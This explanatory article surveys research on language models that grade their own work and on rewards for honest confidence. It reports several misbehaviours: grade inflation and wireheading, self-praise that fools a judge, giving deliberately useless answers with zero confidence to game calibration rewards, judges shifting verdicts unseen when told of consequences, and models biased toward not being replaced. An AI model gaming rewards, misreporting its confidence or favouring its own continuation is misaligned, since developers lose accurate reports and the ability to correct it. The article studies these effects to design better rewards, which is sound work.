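*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves a general version of this. It calls the behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and neglected natural rewards such as food. The paper's lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action is always available and always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1. The best strategy is then to take that action every time. An honest step gives up at least 1 − r on average, and no later step can make up the loss, because the other action would have earned the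 maximum there too.

In symbols, let γ be the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much each later reward counts:

- full marks now and at every later step: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)
- an honest grade now, then the best possible rewards: at most r + γ / (1 − γ)

The first exceeds the second by at least 1 − r, whatever the value of γ.

A model could learn the task and inflate its grades at the same time, because an excellent letter and a blank page get the same reward if the model gives both full marks. The lemma therefore does not imply that the text gets worse. It also does not guarantee that training will find the best strategy. The incentive to inflate grades shrinks as the work improves, since a model whose letters deserve 9.5 gains only 0.05 in reward by claiming a 10.

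### Three ways to treat the grade

To see what training does in practice, Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarize news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

- No self-grade: the model does the task, and an external score is the reward.
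- Self-grade ignored: the model also grades its answer, but the external score is still the reward.
- Self-grade paid: the model grades its answer, and the grade is the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between their grades should come from the payment.

In summarization, the reward rose to about 0.95 when the model's grade determined it, while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 under the external reward. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and still 0.55 when the grade had no effect. In the sentiment task, using the grade as the reward produced much less inflation, about 0.20.

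They attribute such differences to ambiguity, since it is harder to say what makes a good summary than whether a review is positive. But the low inflation for sentiment may only mean that the models were good at the task, because inflation can't exceed one minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of 0.20, while one whose summaries score 0.05 can reach 0.95.

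The summary score adds to the problem because it measures how far the wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores badly. If accuracy was also about 0.20 when the grade had no effect on reward, the grades in that condition averaged about 0.75, which may be reasonable for a decent summary. Rewarding the model for its grade pushed the grades close to 1 and probably also made the summaries worse.

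In another version of the paper, accuracy in summarization levels off around 0.5, and inflation is 0.41 when the grade is the reward. The rewarded grades were near the maximum in both versions, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.92 comes almost entirely from accuracy. In the version with the 0.41 figure, inflation is between −0.02 and 0.03 when the grade is ignored, and Africa and Ting conclude there that self-grading is safe as long as no reward depends on it. An inflation of 0.55 does not support that conclusion, even if the overlap score exaggerates it.

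### Why an ignored grade can stay wrong

The training method helps explain these results. After each round, it makes everything the model wrote, including the grade, more likely if the reward was above the recent average and less likely if it was below.

When the reward ignores the grade, a good summary followed by a 9 makes the 9 more likely. The same summary followed by a 4 would have made the 4 more likely. Over many rounds these adjustments cancel out:

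average over g of (R(y) − b) × ∇ log p(g | y) = 0

where y is the summary, g the grade, R(y) the external reward, b its recent average, and ∇ log p(g | y) the change in the model's weights that would make that grade more likely. The average is zero because the probabilities of all possible grades must always add up to 1. Ignoring the grade therefore removes the reason to inflate it but gives the model no reason to make it accurate. An overconfident model may stay overconfident, unless learning the task happens to change how it grades.

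A much larger model had a similar problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and based its reward on a separate verifier's score of each proof. When they asked the model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They fixed this by also rewarding the model when its assessment agreed with the verifier's.

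When the grade is the reward, high grades become more common until nearly all of them are 10. Every reward then equals the recent average, so the model can learn nothing more from it about grading or summarizing. Before that point, the model can still improve at its task. If it initially gives correct sums higher grades than wrong ones, rewarding high grades also makes correct sums more likely. This may be why Mistral-7B learned the arithmetic task while inflating its grades.

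### Asking for the verdict separately

A developer can make it harder for a model to inflate its grade by taking the grade from a separate prompt instead of letting the model write it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. After each solution, a separate prompt showed the same model the problem and the solution and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability the model gave to "Yes".

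Training adjusted the model only through the text of its solutions, so it could increase its reward only by writing solutions that made "Yes" more likely. At first it did this by solving the problems. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers. Some of that rise may come from learning the required answer format, but this would also apply to training with the true answers.

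Rentschler and Roberts then continued training far beyond that point, and the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the model's verdicts with those of three other models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

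Including the correct answers to a small share of the problems in the evaluating prompt worked better. Accuracy remained stable when 10% of the problems had answers and declined only slightly when 1% did.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a fixed copy of the model as the judge, so that training could not change its standards. Qwen 2.5 7B had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equalled a target, and the judge saw only the final expression. They tried four judging prompts. With three of them, the model eventually found wrong answers that the judge accepted. The fourth and most explicit prompt remained reliable throughout training, and the model improved about as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

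On simple integration problems, the model improved even though the same kind of judge accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and rejected about 10% of correct ones. But Simonds and colleagues could tell which prompts had failed because a program could check the answers. A developer training a model to write letters to landlords has no such program, and might mistake a rising reward for better letters.

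### Self-praise that reaches another grader

Using a separate judge does not solve the problem if the judge reads the model's claims about its own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric, even when its answer lacked the required derivation or explanation, and the judge could give these answers high scores.

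The researchers flagged such answers by searching for typical phrases, then had a language model regrade them with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone. The average score across all answers, flagged or not, fell from 0.83 to 0.42, so about half of the apparent success had depended on the judge accepting what the model wrote about itself.

Showing the judge only the final expression, as Simonds and colleagues did, removes this particular opportunity. Before a judge sees the boiler letter, a program could delete the closing line claiming that the letter follows both instructions. Claims are harder to remove when they are part of the answer, as when a model writes in a proof that a missing step is obvious.

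Self-grading against a rubric sometimes works. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B graded its own answers during training, and its grading did not deteriorate. On a difficult set of health questions, GPT-4.1 scored the trained model's answers higher than the original model's 82.5% of the time. A rubric may help because it ties the grade to specific content instead of a general impression of quality.

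The answers also grew longer during training, and a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. GPT-4.1 may have rewarded some of the same features as the model's own grading. More training might also have led to a collapse, as in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, where the early results looked just as good.

### Rewarding confidence itself

Some developers reward a model's internal confidence instead of a written grade. The reward may be the average log probability the model assigned to an answer's tokens. Other designs compare several attempts at the same question and reward the most common answer. If five of eight attempts give 42, those five receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. Neither approach requires a self-report, but both have the same weakness as rewarding a written grade, because the score comes from the model and isn't checked against the truth.

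*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that such rewards strengthen the preferences a model already has. In the example, training would make 42 more common until nearly every attempt gave it, which raises accuracy if 42 is right but makes the model more certain of a mistake if it is wrong.

In their experiments, every method of this kind produced early gains followed by a decline. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and adjusting the training settings did not prevent the decline. Training on a small set of problems did prevent it, so these rewards may still be useful for brief training on a narrow task. But they also raise the model's confidence whether or not it has learned anything, which is worrying for self-reports.

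### Inflating grades without a reward

Keeping the grade out of the reward may not stop more capable models from inflating it. Africa and Ting worry that a model which understands how people use its grades could inflate them to influence, for example, whether a developer deploys it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it used small models and a very simple form of gaming in which the model only had to write a higher number.

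Related evidence comes from models that judge other models' text. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 responses while varying one sentence in the instructions about the scores' consequences. The largest change was for subtly harmful responses. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the evaluated model being deployed to millions of users. A keyword search found no mention of these consequences in any of that judge's written reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the shift.

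However, the judge did not seem to be weighing the consequences, since the prospect of deployment should have made it stricter. Threatening to shut down the evaluated model permanently also reduced the judge's unsafe verdicts by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for threatening to retrain it. The added sentences may have made the judge more lenient without any strategy on its part.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models in a scenario that gave them a stake in the outcome. Each model decided whether to replace an AI system with one that had slightly better test results. It saw the same results twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model favoured both keeping the current system when in that role and replacing it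 when in the role of the replacement.

Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. They tended to cite the costs of switching when they were the current system and dismiss the same costs when they were the replacement. Some may only have been playing the role in the prompt. Choosing between two systems is also different from grading one's own text. The bias did not simply increase with capability. The rate was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in Africa and Ting's experiment, 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

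## Which rewards make honest confidence pay?

If a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, it gets the most reward by always giving itself the highest grade. A developer with an answer key can instead reward the model for stating a confidence close to the actual result. The model should then get the most reward by stating its true chance of being right, and it should get more reward when that chance is higher. If a reward meets only the first requirement, a model can get more reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

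### Why squaring the error favours the truth

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about the repair deadline in the boiler letter, and its reward falls by the Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome. If it states 90%, it loses 0.01 when the deadline is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.33. If it states 60%, it loses 0.16 when the deadline is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.24.

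The same holds for any chance p of being right and any stated confidence q:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's statement affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or understatement increases the expected penalty. The deadline is already either right or wrong once the model has written it, so p refers to a group of answers. Among all the answers that the model can't distinguish by reliability, p is the share that are right.

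Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential here. Without it, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60% but only 0.40 by stating 100%, so its best policy would be to round every confidence to 0% or 100%.

The second term, p(1 − p), penalizes uncertainty, even when the model reports its confidence honestly. It is zero only when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model usually can't become certain of its answer to a hard question, but it can always avoid this penalty by writing an answer it knows is wrong and giving it a confidence of zero.

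In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model they had already trained to answer questions correctly, and continued training it with the Brier penalty as the only reward. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to almost zero. When they applied the training only to the part of the response after the answer, the model stayed accurate, but its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53).

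### Adding a point for the right answer

Damani and colleagues' solution is to add one point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

- A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)².
- A wrong answer earns −q².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, honesty maximizes this reward because the second term is zero when q equals p. The average reward is then p², so a truthful model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A 30% chance of being right gives an average reward of 0.09, and a 60% chance gives 0.36. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gives 0, so a truthful model does better on average by attempting an answer, even one that is unlikely to be right.

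For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two passages. They gave the model eight passages per question and removed one of the two necessary passages from a third of the training questions and both from another third, so that the model would see questions it could not reliably answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. All the HotpotQA test questions in the table still had both necessary passages. The model did not train on the other six test sets, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

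| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

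Training for correctness alone produced a model whose stated confidence was nearly always 90% to 100%. RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 3, but lowered accuracy by about one point.

The comparison with correctness-only training slightly favours RLCR, because the correctness-only model was not trained to state a confidence. The second model is a stronger baseline, since Damani and colleagues trained it specifically to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. RLCR did slightly better than this second model on HotpotQA, and was more clearly ahead at separating right from wrong answers on other datasets. But when they repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, both had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics, and the second model separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

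The gain comes mostly from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. Requiring the same kind of analysis from the correctness-trained model lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the RLCR model's error rose only to 0.09 when it had to skip the analysis. The method also reduced the error on two other open models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

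An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The RLCR model could also give several contradictory answers high confidence when asked the same unfamiliar question repeatedly.

### How a larger penalty makes wrong answers profitable

A developer who wants better calibration might double the confidence penalty and leave the point for correctness unchanged. A model that has probability p of being right and reports it truthfully then earns an average of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). With a 30% chance of being right, this is −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0, so the model scores higher by giving one than by trying to answer correctly.

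A logarithmic penalty, which is another proper scoring rule, has the same defect. A right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The table shows what a truthful model expects under each reward:

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Doubled penalty | Log penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
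| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every column. It is the better choice when the model's chance of being right is below 50% under the doubled penalty, or below about 65% under the log penalty.

With the doubled penalty, the reward equals twice the RLCR reward minus one point for every right answer. Doubling the RLCR reward doesn't change incentives, so the only effect of the change is to penalize right answers.

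A model can exploit a reward for honest confidence by writing a useless answer and truthfully reporting that the answer is useless. Its performance on the task suffers, but calibration statistics won't reveal this because its stated confidence is accurate.

### Three conditions and two tests

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out exactly which rewards are safe from this. They consider any pair of functions in which a right answer with stated confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), and they set three conditions:

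1. Confidence raises the stakes. As c increases, f(c) rises and g(c) falls.
2. Honesty is optimal. For any chance p of being right, the model expects the most when it states p.
3. Effort is optimal. The reward that an honest model expects rises with its chance of being right.

The third condition matters because a model can always lower its own chance of being right. If it could be right 60% of the time, it can reduce that to 30% by writing nonsense in half of its answers. If an honest model received more reward with a 30% chance than with a 60% chance, this sabotage would increase its reward.

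Tan and colleagues prove that a reward function satisfies a slightly weaker form of the conditions, one that allows ties, exactly when it meets two requirements. First, a small increase in stated confidence c must raise the reward for a right answer and lower the reward for a wrong one in the ratio (1 − c) to c. At 80% confidence, for instance, the extra loss when wrong must be four times the extra gain when right, so a model with an 80% chance of being right gains nothing on average by stating a slightly higher or lower confidence. Second, at confidence close to zero, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one.

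The second test seems too simple to guarantee that effort pays at every level of ability, but it follows from a short calculation. An honest model with chance c expects c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c). The slope of this expression is

f(c) − g(c) + [c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c)]

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two payments. The ratio in the first test makes the bracket zero, which leaves f(c) − g(c), the gap between the payments for right and wrong answers. Since f rises and g falls, the gap is narrowest at zero confidence. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere.

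RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn exactly 0 at zero confidence. If the penalty is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. The reward passes with any penalty weight from 0 to 1 and fails in this same way with any weight above 1. Damani and colleagues had already found this limit for rewards that combine a fixed bonus with a confidence penalty. The theorem extends it to bonuses that depend on the stated confidence.

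The log penalty is harder to repair because it has no upper limit. As the model's confidence approaches zero, the penalty for a right answer eventually exceeds any fixed bonus. Damani and colleagues therefore recommend rules with a limit, such as the Brier score. In practice, a developer can still use the log penalty safely by giving it a small weight. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest confidence a model could express was about half a percent, and multiplying the log penalty by 0.19 was enough for effort to increase the reward at confidences above that level.

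### Rewards from abstention thresholds

Research on when a model should decline to answer has led to the same rewards. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring scheme in which the developer picks a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain, while a model with an 80% chance would average 0.2 points, so it should answer.

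This scheme is appealing because different users can set different thresholds. A tenant who will check the deadline anyway might accept a guess, while one about to go to court might want only near-certain claims. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to teach this directly to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by writing a random threshold into each training prompt and scoring the answer accordingly. The model barely reacted to the threshold. It refused to answer too often even when the prompt set no penalty for mistakes, and it still made mistakes when the threshold was at its maximum.

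Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state a confidence, which a program could later compare with any threshold to decide whether to show the answer. For training, they averaged the reward the model would have received at every threshold t from 0 to 1. They rescaled the points so that at every threshold a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and abstention earned 2t − 1. For a stated confidence q, the average is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, the same as the RLCR reward.

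This gives the squared error a practical meaning. Stating 60% confidence means the model answers only users whose threshold is below 60%. If its true chance of being correct is 40%, users with thresholds between 40% and 60% will get an answer when they would have been better off without one, and the reward penalizes the model for those cases.

Weighting some thresholds more heavily than others produces other rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that satisfies their conditions is such a weighted average, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The fixed amount for a right answer must be at least as large as the one for a wrong answer. The doubled penalty breaks this rule because of its one-point fine.

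A model learns much less from training with a single threshold. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining, so answering was worthwhile only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. When they later asked that model for its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 from correctness-only training. The model had learned at most which side of 50% it was on, and it had not practiced stating its confidence as a number.

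Wu and colleagues trained their model on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. It solved 39.5% of them after training with the averaged reward and 36.1% after correctness-only training. With the averaged reward, its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, up from 0.79, and its calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18. GPT-5 solved 68% with a similar calibration error of 0.16, but its AUROC was only 0.71.

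The model's calibration also improved on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without any training on factual questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 after. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects, and report calibration on a par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison is generous, because Gemini's error was about the same at 0.45 but Grok's was clearly lower at 0.31. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 implies that it claimed roughly 50% confidence on average. A user who relied on its stated confidence would be badly misled.

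Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence measure that involves no self-report. Their training method uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn, and they used this prediction as the confidence. On BeyondAIME, the critic's calibration error was 0.06, a third of the error in the model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic's error was 0.67, so the stated confidence transferred better.

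### Do models exploit the flaw?

A flaw in a reward matters only if training finds it. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, under a range of rewards. They used two sets of mathematics problems, DeepMath and BigMath, as well as ordinary HotpotQA and a modified version with missing passages, similar to the one Damani and colleagues had used for training. In the modified version, questions with both necessary passages count as easy, those with one as medium and those with none as hard. The table shows accuracy after training:

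| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Doubled penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Log penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
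| Log penalty, weight 0.19 | 53.3% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

On DeepMath, the two flawed rewards left the model unable to answer even easy questions. On modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the doubled penalty lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On ordinary HotpotQA, where every test question had both passages, the flawed rewards lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

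The pattern roughly follows the thresholds in the theory. With the correctness-only reward, the model reached about 42% accuracy overall on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, below the 50% at which honest answers become worthwhile under the doubled penalty. On ordinary HotpotQA and BigMath it reached about 66%, and the doubled penalty did little harm. It isn't clear why DeepMath collapsed completely while modified HotpotQA lost mainly the harder questions. In modified HotpotQA, a missing passage is easy to notice, so the model could learn to give up only when one was missing. On DeepMath, its accuracy started at 14% to 20% at every level of difficulty, so it may have had no obvious group of questions worth attempting.

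The theory doesn't predict every result. On the hard questions in BigMath, the model was right only 32% of the time, so the doubled penalty should have favored giving up, yet accuracy barely changed. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will discover the flaw. The expected order was reversed for a second model, Qwen3-4B, on DeepMath, with 79% accuracy under the log penalty and 45% under correctness-only training. Tan and colleagues report high rates of badly formatted output in that experiment, so the figures may be weak evidence about the rewards.

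The less accurate model would have looked better on calibration statistics alone. On modified HotpotQA as a whole, the model with the log penalty answered only 9.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 41.7% for RLCR, but it had a lower calibration error (0.02 vs. 0.06) and a higher AUROC (0.97 vs. 0.75). The average RLCR reward, which equals accuracy minus the Brier score, correctly ranks RLCR higher (0.21 vs. 0.05).

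### The conflicting result on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with the log penalty on HotpotQA and saw no sign of gaming. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for correctness-only training. They had seen gaming in a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. The model trained with the log penalty did this almost every time, while the RLCR model kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. They concluded that gaming is possible but may be rare on realistic questions.

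But their HotpotQA test was unlikely to reveal it. They trained the model on questions with missing passages but tested it on questions with both passages present. If the model had learned to give up when a passage was missing, it probably wouldn't have done so in the test.

Qwen3-4B behaved like such a model in Tan and colleagues' experiments. On modified HotpotQA, the log penalty reduced its accuracy on easy questions by about four points, from 66.6% to 62.8%, and halved its accuracy on hard questions, from 21.3% to 10.5%. Damani and colleagues' model lost 3.5 points on questions like the easy ones, so it could have been gaming the hard ones to a similar degree.

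The choice of test questions can't explain the whole difference, because Tan and colleagues' smaller model fell to 20% on easy questions too, while Damani and colleagues' model stayed near 60%. The smaller model may have been more prone to collapse, and the two groups used different training settings. The difference in prompts might also matter. Tan and colleagues told the smaller model that higher confidence would raise its score if it was right and lower it if wrong, and that its aim was to maximize the score. Damani and colleagues' prompt did not mention a score. Testing their log-penalty model on questions with missing passages would show whether it had learned to give up on them.

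### Errors in marking

The proofs assume that the answer key and the marking are always right. Damani and colleagues accepted a HotpotQA answer only if it matched the key exactly, and Tan and colleagues accepted it if enough of the words overlapped. Either method can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the key.

Suppose the marker rejects one correct answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one. A model with a 90% chance of being right then has an 81% chance of being marked correct, and its expected reward is highest when it states 81%. The model learns to predict the marker's verdict, so its reports understate how often it is right. If the marker were too lenient, they would overstate it. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers because a program can mark those almost perfectly.

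When the necessary passages are missing, "there is not enough information" may be the best possible reply. The experiments count this refusal as a wrong answer, so a truthful model has to give it a confidence of zero. A developer could also count it as a correct answer that deserves 100%. Tan and colleagues leave this choice open, and it determines what the confidence number means to a user.

### Over- and underconfidence

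All rewards that strictly satisfy the three conditions favor the same behavior in a model that knows its chances exactly, but they penalize misstated confidence differently. Under RLCR, overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 20 points. Other safe rewards are lopsided. One of them, the Brier-log hybrid, gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 50%, claiming 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while claiming 30% lowers it by only 0.032. Under this reward, a model that is unsure of its chances does better to err on the low side.

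Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by this bias and found that the models trained with them mostly followed the same order. On BigMath, correctness-only training left Qwen2.5-3B overconfident by 32 points on average. This fell to 18 points with a reward that is lenient towards overconfidence, 2 with RLCR and less than 1 with the hybrid.

These averages combine errors in opposite directions. With RLCR, the model was underconfident by 9 points on easy BigMath questions and overconfident by 19 on hard ones. The hybrid was slightly better on the hard questions, where it was overconfident by 17 points. Someone who uses the model mainly for difficult questions therefore can't rely on a low average error.

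Punishing overconfidence more heavily also reduced accuracy. On DeepMath, overall accuracy was 26% with the hybrid reward, compared with 41% for RLCR and 42% for correctness only, even though the hybrid satisfies all three conditions. This is probably because the hybrid gives very little reward for effort when the chance of success is low. A truthful model with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.02 under the hybrid, 0.04 under RLCR and 0.20 under the correctness-only reward. The conditions guarantee that improvement increases the expected reward, but not that the increase is large enough to affect training.

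### Partly correct answers

RLCR needs each output to be judged right or wrong as a whole, but a letter can contain four correct facts and one wrong date. One solution is for the model to state its confidence in each claim. Wu and colleagues did this for mathematical solutions, where they knew only whether the final answer was right. The model stated its confidence in every step, and a formula combined these into a single number used in the reward.

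The formula for combining step confidences affects how accurate they are. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps and the model gives each of them 80%. Multiplying these figures gives 11% for the whole solution, which is suitably low even though each step's figure is too high. If the formula instead takes the lowest of the ten, the model can reach 11% only by giving that figure to at least one step, ideally the weakest. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME, taking the lowest figure gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before this training. The calibration error was still substantial, at 0.26.

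Taking the lowest figure suits a proof, which fails if one step fails. The facts in a letter are more independent, so a wrong date doesn't make the landlord's address wrong. If each fact is in an answer key, a developer could apply the RLCR reward to each one and add up the results. But every claim would then earn some reward, and obvious claims would earn the most, so the model could raise its total by padding the letter with them.

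A developer could also score the whole letter by the share of its facts that are right, have the model predict that share, and set the reward to the share minus the squared error of the prediction. This still rewards an honest prediction, but working to improve the letter no longer always raises the reward. A letter that is certain to score 0.6 receives a reward of 0.6. A letter with a 70% chance of being entirely right and a 30% chance of being entirely wrong scores 0.7 on average, but an honest model receives an average reward of only 0.49 for it, because its prediction of 0.7 is off by either 0.3 or 0.7. The model therefore gets a higher reward for writing the worse letter, whose score it can predict. The same problem can arise with any graded attribute, including those with no answer key that depend on a judge's score.

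## Can a model learn to predict a judge's scores for its text?

Rewards for honest confidence need an answer key, and there is none for how helpful or coherent the boiler letter is. A developer can instead get scores from a judge, have the model predict them, and reward a close match. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models this way in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, using a method called Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE). They conclude that the models could largely predict the judge's scores before training, and that training only brought the ability out. Whether they are right depends on how well a model would do by predicting the same scores every time.

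### Training the answer and the scores

Under SEE, the model writes an answer and then gives it five whole-number scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A program removes these scores and passes the answer to GPT-5.4, the judge, which scores the same five attributes. The reward has two parts:

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × agreement

quality = (helpfulness + correctness + coherence) / 27

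agreement = (1 − average error / 9)²

Quality uses only the judge's scores, so the model can't raise it by giving itself high scores. The average error is the mean gap between the model's scores and the judge's across all five attributes. Complexity and verbosity count towards agreement but not quality, because a more complex or wordier answer isn't always better. A response with missing or badly formatted scores gets −1, however good the answer is.

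Suppose the model reports 8, 8, 9, 3 and 4 for the boiler letter, and GPT-5.4 gives it 6, 5, 8, 3 and 5. The average error is 1.4 points, so agreement is 0.71. Quality is 19/27, or 0.70, and the reward is about 0.71.

The first phase of SEE is reinforcement learning with this reward, applied to the whole response. The second phase trains only the scores:

1. Collect the answers from the first phase, with the judge's scores.
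2. Select up to 400 of them, drawing as evenly as possible from low, middle and high scores on each attribute.
3. Replace the model's own scores with the judge's.
4. Train the model to write those scores after those answers, counting only errors in the score tokens.

The last step trains the model only on the report, not on the answer. The selection includes poor answers so that the model learns which texts get low scores, and training on the whole response would also teach it to write those answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the whole response, quality on one test set fell from 0.704 to 0.652, barely above the untrained model's 0.644. Agreement also fell, from 0.731 to 0.674.

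The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce the answer and the scores. In a run with the second phase alone, quality fell below the untrained model's on all four test sets. The drop was tiny on one but nearly 0.1 on two others. But in direct comparisons, GPT-5.4 judged these answers almost as good as the untrained model's. The quality figures also exclude badly formatted responses, so part of the drop may come from comparing different sets of responses.

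The two phases alternate 15 times over the same 160 prompts. Although the prompts are few, GPT-5.4 scores about 19,200 answers, because the model writes eight each time it sees a prompt.

### Agreement before and after training

On about 5,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues compared SEE with the untrained model and with a version trained only in the first phase. They call this version Adapted RLCR, after the method that rewards calibrated confidence, but it uses SEE's agreement formula instead of the Brier score. Comparing SEE with Adapted RLCR therefore tests the second phase and gives little evidence about which formula is better.

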